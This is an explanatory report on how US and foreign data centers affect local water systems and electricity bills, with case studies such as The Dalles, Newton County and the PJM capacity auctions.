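Most US data centers cool their computers with water from municipal systems, which provide 97% of the industry's water, according to Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). They share this water with the local utility's other customers, many of whom live far from the site. In a large city, a data center is often a minor customer, but in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,000, Google uses more than a third of the water. The best-documented effects on other customers are on the cost and spare capacity of small water systems. Some residents also blame data centers for damaged wells, but the cause is still in dispute in the best-known case, in Georgia.

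### How the heat gets out

In many data centers, a loop of chilled water takes heat from the servers and passes it to a second loop, which carries it outdoors. Most of the water loss happens in the second loop (Masanet 2026, *Estimating data center water use*).

In evaporative cooling, the operator has to replace the water that evaporates from the towers. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator also regularly drains some of it and adds fresh water. Dry cooling, often called air cooling, uses fans and sealed coils instead, although some dry systems spray water into the incoming air on hot days.

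In a "closed loop," the same liquid keeps circulating. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW data center takes about 0.5 to 1.5 million liters, as much as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. But a data center with a closed loop at its servers can also have a tower outside that evaporates water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indiana campus with a closed-loop system. The owner has still reserved 8 million gallons (30 million liters) a day because the campus will evaporate water in the hottest weather.

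Dry cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, but the difference depends on the system and the season. Amazon says chillers typically need 25% to 35% more electricity than its own system, which evaporates water only in hot weather. The gap can be smaller over a full year. Han and colleagues report that one company's mostly dry-cooled site in Nevada used 6% to 10% more electricity per unit of computing than a site that relied heavily on evaporation.

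That extra electricity also takes water, because many power plants evaporate water for cooling. Suppose dry cooling adds 10 MW to the demand of a site with 100 MW of computers, or 240,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. Estimates in *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) imply that power plants consume 1.1 to 1.95 liters per kWh, depending on how researchers count hydropower. Power plants would therefore consume roughly 260,000 to 470,000 liters a day to meet the added demand. A typical evaporative system would lose more than a million liters a day at the site, so dry cooling would still save water overall, but it would increase exhaust from the power plants.

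Newer AI equipment may ease this trade-off. Some liquid-cooled racks can run on coolant as warm as 45°C. By Masanet's rule of thumb, a dry cooler can supply coolant at that temperature without a chiller until the outdoor air reaches about 40°C. But air still cools about a fifth or more of the equipment in liquid-cooled AI racks, and air-cooled equipment generally needs lower temperatures.

### One data center's water

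Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source, and consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise does not return. Han and colleagues found that data centers consume about 75% of what they withdraw, compared with about 12% for other customers of public water systems. A typical home sends 85 to 95% of its water back through the sewer, and a town downstream may use that water again.

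The industry measures water efficiency in liters per kWh of electricity that the computers use. One widely quoted figure, 1.8 liters, comes from a Berkeley Lab study with data for 2014, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Here’s How Much Water All US Data Centers Consume*. A 100 MW computing load uses 2.4 million kWh a day, so at that rate it would consume 4.3 million liters (1.1 million gallons) of water a day.

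More recent figures are lower. Han and colleagues calculated that five large technology companies averaged 0.55 liters of water per kWh at their US data centers in 2024. In 2025, Google used 1.15 liters per kWh and Amazon used 0.12, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*. The table applies each rate to the same 100 MW load.

| Liters per kWh | Liters a day | Share of all water used in The Dalles | Southwestern golf courses | Irrigated farmland |
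|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (older average) | 4.3 million | 30% | 2.8 | 158 hectares |
| 1.15 (Google, 2025) | 2.8 million | 19% | 1.8 | 101 hectares |
| 0.55 (five companies, 2024) | 1.3 million | 9% | 0.9 | 48 hectares |
| 0.12 (Amazon, 2025) | 0.3 million | 2% | 0.2 | 11 hectares |

The Dalles uses about 14 million liters of water a day, including Google's share. The golf course figure, about 1.5 million liters a day averaged over the year, comes from Trellis's comparison. The farmland column is based on a farmer applying one meter of water a year, which is plausible for a crop that needs a lot of water in a dry region. The rates are not strictly comparable, because Amazon's appears to count withdrawal while the five-company average counts consumption.

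At the 2024 average, a 100 MW data center consumes a little less water than a golf course and about as much as a small irrigated farm. But farms and golf courses often draw from their own wells or canals, while data centers mostly use treated drinking water.

### Why the hottest day matters

A water utility has to build its treatment plant, pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand. Data centers usually reach their peak in hot weather, when other customers also use more water. Han and colleagues compare users by their peaking factor, the highest daily use divided by the average. It is typically 1.5 to 2.5 for ordinary customers and 3 to 10 for data centers.

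A site that seldom needs water can have an even higher peaking factor. The owner of a planned AI data center in Wisconsin requested 700,000 gallons (2.6 million liters) a day, although the site would use only about 23,000 gallons on an average day, which gives a peaking factor of about 30.

Amazon's figures show why a low average can mislead. The company says its data centers need no cooling water about 90% of the time. If they use the whole year's cooling water in the other 10%, they use about 1.2 liters per kWh during those hours. A 100 MW load that averages 0.3 million liters a day would need 2.9 million liters on a day when the coolers ran for 24 hours, or about 1 million if they ran for eight.

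Han and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling for a 100 MW load needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water a day at its peak, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate. Many towns could not supply that much. In the latest federal survey, from 2006, water systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people averaged 840,000 gallons (3.2 million liters) a day of spare treatment capacity. The survey is old, but utilities usually expand only as fast as their population grows, so the typical margin has probably not changed much.

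Some utilities have objected to data centers' peak water use. In 2022, the water utility in West Des Moines, Iowa, said it would consider new data centers only if they could greatly reduce their peak use. One data center there uses little water in cool months but so much in summer that it was the utility's largest customer for the year in both 2024 and 2025.

Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, told Latitude Media that people misread these contracts when they treat a site's maximum as its normal use. He calls this a "peak capacity fallacy", like assuming that a car always travels at its top speed. He is right about yearly use, but a utility can't promise the same capacity to someone else, even if the data center needs it for only a few days. In Botetourt County, Virginia, officials agreed to provide a Google campus with up to 2 million gallons a day by 2028,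 and possibly 8 million later. According to a county record quoted by Han and colleagues, the expansion of a Virginia project with the same volumes "will limit the water supply available" to nearby communities.

Han and colleagues estimate that data centers nationwide could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030. New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. If the industry cuts its water use per kWh by 10% a year, the estimate falls to between 227 and 604 million. Storage tanks can supply water for a few hot hours, but they are much less useful in a heat wave that lasts for weeks.

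### National totals

Data centers' estimated water use is fairly modest on site, but larger and much less certain at the power plants that supply them. According to Latitude Media, Berkeley Lab estimated that US data centers consumed 17 billion gallons directly in 2023 and 12 times as much indirectly, mostly at power plants. Guidi and Dominici instead modeled 472 hyperscale sites.

| Estimate | On site (billion liters a year) | At power plants (billion liters a year) |
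|---|---|---|
| All US data centers, 2023 | 66 | 800 |
| 472 hyperscale sites, with hydropower | 74 | 226 |
| 472 hyperscale sites, without hydropower | 74 | 128 |

Hydropower probably explains much of the gap between the power plant figures. Water evaporates from the reservoirs behind dams, and researchers disagree about how much of it to assign to electricity. Masanet cites a source in which hydropower consumes 84 liters per kWh if all the evaporation is assigned to it, but 4.3 liters if researchers subtract what would have evaporated without the dam and divide the rest between electricity and the reservoir's other uses, such as irrigation.

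Guidi and Dominici's on-site estimate may be too high. The five companies in Han and colleagues' sample run about 86% of US hyperscale computing and consumed 31 billion liters of water in 2024. Scaling that up gives about 37 billion liters for all hyperscale operators, half of Guidi and Dominici's total. Much of the difference arises because the electricity use in their model is higher than the companies' own figures suggest. The model also applies the same water efficiency to every site, so it is better evidence of where the demand is than of how much water any one site uses.

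On-site water use and power plant water use affect different regions. On-site use overlaps with water stress mainly in the West and the south-central states. Power plant use is highest in a few grid regions, often in the East, and three regions account for 59% of it. Power plants mostly use water that is not fit to drink, so they compete less with households than with farms, fish and other users of the same river.

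Projections vary even more. Masanet shows that published assumptions could put on-site consumption in 2030 anywhere from 66 billion to 1.5 trillion liters. The higher figure is based on about twice as much computing and 11 times as much water per kWh as the lower one. The total therefore depends much more on the cooling equipment companies choose than on the number of data centers.

### Is it a lot of water?

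Google points out that US data centers use less than 1% of the water that Americans put on their lawns, and Amazon makes a similar comparison. These comparisons are useful against claims that data centers are draining the country's water.

Public water systems are a better basis for comparison, since they provide nearly all of the industry's water. Han and colleagues project that by 2030 data centers could account for about 1% of the water these systems withdraw and 4% to 7% of what their customers consume. Large improvements in efficiency could halve those shares. But the national figures would not show the towns where one company is the largest customer.

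The Water Foundation reports that two-thirds of new data center construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress. Researchers usually measure water stress as the share of a basin's renewable supply that people already use, and they call it high at 40% or more. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) reports that the company took half of its water worldwide from areas with high water stress.

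Many fast-growing American cities are in stressed basins, and the *Nature Cities* study found no clear link between water stress and the number of data centers in an area, so the two-thirds figure does not show that companies seek out dry places. Stress in a basin is also a poor guide to whether a particular utility can meet demand, since a desert city may have secured decades of supply and a county in rainy Georgia may run out of treatment capacity.

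The dry Arizona cities of Phoenix, Mesa and Avondale cap industrial water use and require developers to find additional supplies, according to Quartz (2026).

### What companies disclose

A town can't plan for a data center's water demand without knowing how large it will be. Large operators often negotiate through shell companies and ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, Latitude Media reports. The operators say this secrecy keeps land prices from rising. The contracted water volumes in Botetourt County became public only after a local news outlet, the Roanoke Rambler, sued the water authority.

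Google has published water use for individual sites since late 2022. Microsoft followed in 2026 (Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*), but Amazon and Meta report company totals. Seven of the world's 20 largest operators publish no water efficiency figure, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a study that Amazon funded. Of the other 13, some count water withdrawn and others count water consumed. Almost none report drinking water and recycled wastewater separately.

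Yearly totals also don't show water use on the hottest day, which utilities most need to know. Even planners who talk to the companies directly can struggle to get steady forecasts. The City of Covington's *One Water Resources Analysis*, which covers the Newton County area of Georgia, notes that demand forecasts from large industrial users "fluctuated vastly" while consultants were preparing it.

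Missing data make it hard to say who is affected by data centers' water use. National siting studies compare census tracts, but a water system can serve dozens of tracts or only part of one. To test for inequality, researchers would need to match each data center to its utility's customers and to nearby households with private wells. For now, the evidence comes from individual places. About 40,000 of the country's 50,000 community water systems each serve 3,300 people or fewer, and few of those could supply a large new customer.

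### Newton County, Georgia

Newton County, east of Atlanta, has about 120,000 residents, roughly half of them Black. Meta built a data center there, and such sites typically use around 500,000 gallons (1.9 million liters) a day, according to The Spokesman-Review. The water request for another data center project in 2025 was about 6 million gallons a day. A water authority representative said, "we just don't have the water", Han and colleagues report.

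PPC Land cites a forecast that the county will have a water deficit by 2030. Water rates were due to rise 33% over two years, compared with the usual increase of about 2% a year. The increase pays for upgrades to serve both new industry and other growth, so data centers are responsible for part of it, but no published figure shows how much. All customers pay it, and it takes a larger share of a poor household's income.

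A separate dispute concerns the quality of well water. Jeff and Beverly Morris of Mansfield, a small town in the county, now bring in 55 gallons of water a day for their two horses and about 50 gallons a month for themselves, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). In September 2026, local families sued Meta, accusing its data center of tainting their well water. A data center could face a similar complaint even if it used no cooling water.

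Meta apologized to the Morrises in June 2025 and described steps it would take. It told Fortune (2026) that a third-party study it commissioned had found no connection between the data center and the well problem. A study the defendant paid for can't settle the matter, but the families have not yet proved their case. The EPA says that neither it nor Georgia regulates private drinking water wells, so the lawsuit may be the families' best chance of an independent answer.

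Wealthier neighbors of data centers have also complained. In 2025, residents of an affluent subdivision in Fayette County, south of Atlanta, noticed low water pressure. The county then discovered that a data center campus owned by the company QTS had used nearly 30 million gallons without being billed (Skibell, 2026, *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water*). QTS later paid double the normal rate. Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* puts the site's use at under 1% of the county's water production and denies that it affects household pressure. Unlike the billing failure, the campus's link to the low pressure is not well documented.

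### The Dalles, Oregon

Google opened its first data center in The Dalles, a mostly white city on the Columbia River, in 2006. Its water use there grew fivefold between 2012 and 2025, to about 550 million gallons (2.1 billion liters) a year, or nearly 40% of the city's total, according to Latitude Media.

Residents learned these numbers only after a lawsuit. The city sued in October 2021 to keep Google's water use secret after the district attorney agreed that it was a public record. The city settled a year later and now releases the figures every year, according to Uplift Local's *Trust Issues Rise to the Surface in The Dalles Water Dispute*.

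Also in 2021, the city guaranteed Google a certain amount of water each year for two new buildings. In return, Google agreed to give the city water facilities worth about $28.5 million, as Ehrlich (2026) reports in *The Dalles’ Mayor Called OPB’s Data Center Story Inaccurate*.

The current dispute is over a plan by The Dalles to enlarge a reservoir in the Mount Hood National Forest. OPB's *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026) links the expansion to Google. The mayor, Richard Mays, told OPB that Google was "really not a factor in this at all", and Google denies being behind the city's request for federal land. But the city's 2024 water plan sets aside at least a million gallons a day for an unnamed industrial user, about as much as Google was using.

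The usage figures favor OPB's account. Google used 12% of the city's water in 2012, according to a reprint of the story in The Corvallis Advocate. Together with the fivefold growth, that implies everyone else used about 800 million gallons that year and only slightly more in 2025, so Google accounts for nearly all of the increase. The city may have other reasons for a larger reservoir, such as drought, and its former public works director has challenged the story's premise.

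The project could also affect tribes that are not customers of the city's water system. In treaties signed in 1855, the Confederated Tribes of Warm Springs and three other tribes gave up most of their land along the Columbia and its tributaries but kept the right to fish at their accustomed places. Streams such as the Dog River, which the city draws on, carry cold water toward the Columbia, which dams have slowed and warmed. Sierra Club's *Data Centers Are Hogging This Town’s Water* warns that taking more of this water could disrupt ancestral fishing grounds. The article includes no measurements of fish loss or warming due to Google and no comment from Warm Springs, so the harm is plausible but not yet shown.

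### Quincy, Washington, and Querétaro, Mexico

Microsoft's new figures can be used to compare places for which there were previously only rumors. The table covers the year to June 2025 and shows each site's water withdrawal divided by its total electricity use.

| Location | Withdrawal (million liters) | Liters per kWh | Recycled or other non-drinking water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quincy, Washington | 1,292 | 0.94 | 74% |
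| Phoenix, Arizona | 981 | 1.03 | None reported |
| San Antonio, Texas | 420 | 0.29 | 79% |
| Boydton, Virginia | 362 | 0.12 | None reported |
| Querétaro, Mexico | 19 | 2.99 | None reported |

Microsoft withdraws more water in Quincy, the mostly Hispanic farming town, than at any other location on its list. Only a quarter of that water, about 0.9 million liters a day, comes from the drinking supply. That is roughly what 1,800 American homes use indoors, a considerable amount for a small town. Microsoft's figures do not show whether other customers have paid more or run short of water as a result.

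Querétaro is a dry state in central Mexico with a growing cluster of data centers. Microsoft's sites there withdrew only about 52,000 liters a day, as much as 100 American homes use indoors. They withdrew a lot of water per kWh, but they used so little electricity that offices and start-up work could distort that rate. If the sites grew to 100 MW at the same rate, they would withdraw more than 7 million liters a day.

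Microsoft also reports that it restored 1,119 million liters to watersheds in the Querétaro area, nearly 60 times what it withdrew. Restoration projects may recharge an aquifer or repair a stream without adding water to the supply that people share with a data center. The figures cover only sites that Microsoft owns, not the whole cluster.

### Cerrillos, Chile, and Canelones, Uruguay

In two South American cases, Google changed its cooling plans before building. In Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago, it received a permit for a data center that could draw up to 169 liters of groundwater a second, or 14.6 million liters a day. Residents objected during a drought that had lasted more than a decade. In 2024, an environmental court partly revoked the permit because the review had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google then said it would restart the application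 with air cooling.

Google first planned to use 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day at its data center in Canelones, next to Uruguay's capital, Montevideo. The figure became public after a researcher went to court to get it from the environment ministry. In 2023, a severe drought forced the state water company to mix salty river water into the Montevideo area's tap water, and people protested against the data center. Google switched to air cooling there too.

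Google changed its plans before either project had taken any cooling water, so residents' fears about the supply were never tested. In both cases, the company had a design that used far less water but adopted it only after the volumes became public and people objected.

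## Who pays for the grid that data centers need?

A new data center can lower other customers' electricity bills by helping to pay for existing power plants and lines, or raise them by adding costs, especially when the grid has little spare capacity. Studies of US electricity prices up to 2024 disagree about which effect was larger. Since June 2025, data centers have clearly raised costs on the PJM grid, which covers all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Many of the households that pay more live far from any data center.

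### How one customer changes other people's bills

Data centers can raise bills in four ways:

1. Energy prices. In most wholesale markets, the most expensive plant needed at a given time sets the price for everyone, and more demand brings in more expensive plants. *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve working paper, estimates that existing data centers have raised US wholesale prices by 3% to 5% on average, and by much more near the largest clusters.
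2. Capacity prices. Some markets also pay generators to be available at peak demand. When capacity is scarce, a small increase in demand can raise this price sharply.
3. New lines and substations. Utilities recover this cost over decades.
4. Power plants for demand that may not arrive. If a data center never opens or closes early, the remaining customers may owe the rest of the cost.

*The Local Costs of the AI Boom*, by NCRC, a coalition that promotes community investment, argues that everyone's bills go up because utilities spread the cost of new lines and plants over all customers. But data centers pay bills too. Suppose a utility's costs are $10 billion a year and its customers use 100 million MWh, so they pay an average of $100 per MWh. Data centers then add 10 million MWh.

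| Added cost of serving the data centers, per MWh | What the data centers pay, per MWh | What everyone else pays, per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $80 | $98 |
| $60 | $50 | $101 |
| $150 | $80 | $107 |

Other customers save money when data centers pay more than they add to total costs. Spare capacity keeps the added cost low, but a discount for the data centers can cancel the savings. The added cost includes any increase in the price other customers pay for power from existing plants, and this increase is the main problem in PJM.

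### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM holds auctions, normally three years ahead, to buy enough capacity for the highest demand it forecasts plus a reserve. Suppose existing customers need 100,000 MW, and plant owners offer enough to meet that need for $50 per megawatt-day (one megawatt for one day) or less. Data centers then add 5,000 MW of demand, and the owner of the last plant needed to meet it offers its capacity at $300. The highest accepted offer sets the price for every plant, so the existing customers' yearly cost rises from $1.8 billion to $11 billion, although they need no more capacity than before. The data centers also pay $300, but only for their own 5,000 MW. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants.

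*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, lists the actual prices. The table converts them to a yearly cost for a household that accounts for 2.5 kilowatts of peak demand. At $325 per megawatt-day, for example, that household's share costs about 81 cents a day.

| Year (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | Household's yearly cost | Part due to data centers |
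|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $26 | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $246 | $156 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $300 | about $128 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $304 | about $129 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $297 | $113 |

The last column is based on estimates by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, of how much data center demand added to each auction's total. For 2025/26, the monitor attributed $9.3 billion of $14.7 billion to data centers, RTO Insider reports. For 2028/29, it attributed $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion, or 38%, according to its *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The data center share over all four auctions is $29.4 billion, or 46%. For the two middle years, the table uses their combined share, about 42%.

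The data centers' part fell even though data center demand in PJM's forecasts rose from 7,927 to 21,470 MW. Much of the drop is probably due to a price cap that PJM agreed on with the region's governors. The last three auctions all reached the cap. Without it, the latest price would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. At that price, the same household would have owed $506 a year.

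High prices have not yet brought much new supply. The July 2026 auction secured only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades, less than 0.4% of the total, according to PJM. Lahvis and colleagues blame permit delays, equipment shortages and uncertainty about future demand. They also argue that a price guaranteed for only one year is too weak an incentive to build a plant that will run for decades.

Some analysts put more of the blame on PJM. Greene and Willey (2026), in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, argue that the market depends too much on short-term prices. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own model of the grid.

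These explanations are compatible with the monitor's. When supply is tight, removing the data centers or correcting the model could each lower the price substantially, so the two estimates may count some of the same dollars.

Capacity is also only one part of wholesale costs. From January to June 2026, power in PJM cost $114.50 per MWh, 50% more than a year earlier. According to Monitoring Analytics, data centers' effect on capacity prices accounted for $11.11 of that. The energy component rose from $49.21 to $72.68, mostly because of the winter. It averaged $155 in January, when a severe storm hit, and less than $48 in each month from March to June. Data centers therefore didn't cause the whole 50% increase, but the $11.11 understates their total effect because it leaves out whatever they added to energy and transmission costs.

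### Why the studies disagree

In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) found that data centers raised local electricity prices. They compared US counties from 1995 to 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. Because companies look for places with cheap power, which could distort a simple comparison, the researchers predicted each county's data center growth from two older characteristics: its distance to long-haul fiber cables and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They combined these with the industry's growth abroad, which conditions in a single US county are unlikely to have caused.

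The prediction depends on the assumption that fiber and college populations affect electricity prices only through data centers. Places with both tend to be cities, where land and labor costs could have pushed up rates. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because the units are unclear. The paper's summary statistics list the average price change from 1995 to 2020 as 0.038 and label it a percentage change. But US prices rose by nearly 4 cents per kWh in that time, or more than half, so the number looks like a change in dollars per kWh.

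*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion using state-level data from 2015 to 2024. A 10% increase in data center capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4%. From 2019 to 2024, capacity grew 160% in the average customer's state, which implies that rates were about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute.

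They explain that much of a grid's cost is fixed, so if it has room for more customers, adding them reduces the share each one pays. In their model, new demand lowers average prices as long as producing the extra power and the capacity to back it up costs less than the current average cost.

This study also depends on predicting data centers indirectly, from the miles of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. The link between those miles and data centers is fairly weak by the usual statistical standard, but a test designed for weak links still ruled out a price increase. Simpler evidence from Virginia is consistent with this result. Data centers use more than 20% of the state's electricity, but rates there rose about as much as the national average between 2019 and 2024.

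Both findings could be right, because a state's average price can fall while prices rise in the counties where data centers cluster. Timing may matter as well, since another version of the paper by Alvarez and colleagues reports that the price increases came after the effects on jobs. One possible reason is that early data centers used spare capacity and later ones required new construction.

Neither study covers the period of high capacity prices, which began in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse their result, and PJM now has such limits. Their study also uses rates only from companies that both sell and deliver power to their customers. This probably leaves out many households in states such as Ohio and Pennsylvania, where people can buy power from a separate supplier and market prices affect their bills more directly.

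A better test would track household bills through 2028, separating energy, capacity and delivery charges. It could compare utilities that own their power plants with neighboring utilities that buy power from the market. If spare capacity explains the disagreement, data centers should lower bills where plants are plentiful and raise them where plants are scarce.

Most forecasts show electricity costs rising. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs projected the AI buildout would raise them 6% between 2026 and 2027, and another 3% by 2028.

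*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) uses a model of Texas to show how much depends on planning. The model adds 371 announced projects totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030.

| Scenario | Increase for households | Yearly cost at 1,000 kWh a month |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.64 cents per kWh | $197 |
| New gas plants allowed near data centers | 0.92 cents | $110 |
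| Data centers don't share transmission costs | 1.87 cents | $224 |

Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase in the main case, and transmission charges account for the rest. Households pay less when data centers help pay for the lines, as the last row shows, which supports part of the fixed-cost argument. The dollar amounts are based on developers building everything they have announced, which is unlikely.

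### Households and industry

Factories pay PJM's capacity price too. An energy company executive quoted by Utility Dive expects the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer to rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. But a factory can often lower its charge by cutting production during the few hours that determine its share of peak demand, while a family can do much less to cut its use on the hottest afternoon of the year.

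State regulators decide how to divide the cost of a utility's own lines and plants among groups of customers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Virginia’s Data Center Alley Is a Cautionary Tale for Equity and Climate* (2026) reports that households will pay for 55% of the nearly $8 billion in infrastructure that the utility Dominion plans. The figure doesn't show whether households will pay too much, because they often account for a larger share of peak demand than of yearly electricity use, and utilities build for the peak. To judge this, regulators would need to know how much of the $8 billion Dominion would spend without data centers.

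The institute also cites a Harvard study of special contracts that give technology companies lower rates, and argues that residents often cover the difference. These contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders can rarely check whether a company pays its full cost. Watten and colleagues found no sign of widespread cost shifting. Within a state, 10% higher electricity sales to businesses were associated with households paying about 1% less for the same amount of power. This average covers businesses of all kinds, so it can't rule out an unfair contract with a particular data center.

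### Energy burden and shutoffs

Energy burden is the share of a household's income spent on energy bills. The Roosevelt Institute cites a finding by the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy that a quarter of low-income households spend more than 15% of their budget on energy, compared with about 3% for the average household.

The rise in PJM's capacity price between 2024/25 and 2028/29 costs the household in the table an extra $271 a year. That is 1.1% of a $25,000 income but 0.2% of a $150,000 income. The gap is somewhat smaller in practice because richer families tend to have larger homes and use more power when demand peaks.

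A 2020 study by the same council found that the median Black household spent a 43% larger share of its income on energy than the median white household, and that the share was 20% larger for Hispanic households. An equal increase in everyone's rates would therefore take a larger share of income from these groups. The neighborhoods that host data centers have above-average incomes, so the people who can least afford the higher bills mostly live elsewhere.

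Some families that fall behind on their electric bills lose service. In 2021, researchers at Indiana University reported that among low-income Americans, Black and Hispanic households were more likely than white ones to have their electricity shut off. Higher electric rates probably lead to more shutoffs, but the effect of data centers is hard to isolate because rates have risen for several reasons. Many utilities also don't publish shutoff numbers by neighborhood.

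### Customers far from any data center

The latest capacity price is the same across the PJM region, from Chicago to the New Jersey coast. How much of it a household pays depends more on how the local utility gets its power than on the distance to a data center. Utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts avoid the auction price for that capacity. New Jersey's utilities sold their plants years ago, and customers there are "directly and fully exposed" to PJM's markets, according to Lahvis and colleagues. Average bills in the state rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

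Dominion, by contrast, owns most of the plants that serve its Virginia customers. Virginia's data centers could therefore raise a New Jersey family's electric bill more than a Virginia family's. In Washington, D.C., which has few large data centers, retail electricity prices rose 23.7% in the year to February 2026, the largest increase in the country.

Like the West Virginians who live with the coal plants' pollution, these customers have no vote on data centers in Virginia. PJM's rules are up to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), not New Jersey's regulators.

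### Paying for demand that may not arrive

PJM's auctions rely on forecasts, and developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project. According to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026), utilities have recently cut their forecasts for large customers.

The July auction fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability target, so PJM planned a "backstop" purchase of about that much. Analysts at the bank Jefferies now think PJM may need as little as 630 MW. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. At that price, the original amount would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years, while 630 MW would cost about $1.9 billion over the same period. If PJM had signed contracts for the larger amount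 before the forecasts fell, customers could have owed billions for plants they did not need.

The next regular auction, for 2029/30, is due in December 2026. In August, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, asked PJM to prevent excessive prices (*Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, 2026). It noted that PJM was adopting a stricter review of data center forecasts but usually finishes its new forecast in February, two months after the auction. In November, other state advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the auction (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

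### Separate tariffs and minimum payments

A large-user tariff puts data centers in their own rate class, so regulators can charge them for the costs they cause. Many of these tariffs include a minimum payment. For example, if a utility builds equipment for a campus that reserves 500 MW but uses only 200 MW, a tariff with an 85% minimum requires the company to pay for 425 MW. Without a minimum, other customers could have to cover most of the cost of the unused 300 MW.

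Ohio has one of the clearest results so far. In July 2025, regulators approved a rule for new data centers above 25 megawatts in the territory of the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, they must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less. Developers' requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The rule seems to have removed many speculative projects from the forecast, which can protect customers from paying for plants that aren't needed, though the drop in requests does not show that bills fell.

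Dominion will have a similar tariff from January 2027. Its largest new customers will have to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the delivery capacity and 60% of the generating capacity they reserve. Because the minimum for generation is lower, other customers will still carry some of the risk that Dominion builds too many power plants.

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires new users of at least 75 MW to pay for grid studies, contribute to the cost of connecting, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. The grid operator can also cut their power in an emergency if they connect after 2025. The Roosevelt Institute overstates the law's effect when it writes that the law blocks companies from shifting data center costs to residents. In the Texas model, most of the increase comes from wholesale prices, which would rise even if every data center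 paid for its own connection.

### Requiring data centers to bring their own power

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, wants data centers to contract for their own new generation. Those that can't would buy capacity in a separate auction, so their demand would no longer raise the price for everyone else. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from higher costs. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep this promise under PJM's current rules.

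PJM has made little progress toward such a system. It proposed sometimes cutting power to large users that lack new generation to match their demand. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). That same month, the Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

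PJM now wants to divide the cost of the backstop purchase according to how much demand from large users grows in each area, starting with a purchase in March 2027. But the bill would go to the companies that supply electricity to customers, which could still pass it on to households. PJM acknowledges that the plan depends on states protecting their customers, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. Joint Consumer Advocates objected to an earlier version, arguing that suppliers with no data centers among their customers could end up paying.

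New power plants beside data centers can limit the rise in electricity bills elsewhere, and in the Texas model they reduce the increase for households by 44%. They can also move pollution closer to the data centers' neighbors, as the turbines did at Southaven.

### Ireland

Ireland reached these limits earlier than most countries. Data centers used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the national statistics office. The grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin because the network there lacked spare capacity.

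Ireland's energy regulator ruled in December 2025 that a new data center must provide generation or storage, on-site or nearby, that can match its own demand and supply the grid. After a transition period of several years, it must also get 80% of its yearly electricity from new renewable sources in Ireland. The rules are too recent to have affected household bills.

From 2010 to 2022, Irish households paid higher network charges so that large electricity users, including data centers, could pay lower ones. The policy was meant to attract large companies and was unrelated to scarce power.

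### Power quality and outages

Data centers may also reduce the quality of their neighbors' electricity. Grid voltage should rise and fall in a smooth wave, 60 times a second in the United States. Computer power supplies can draw current unevenly and distort the wave, which can make motors run hot and shorten the life of appliances.

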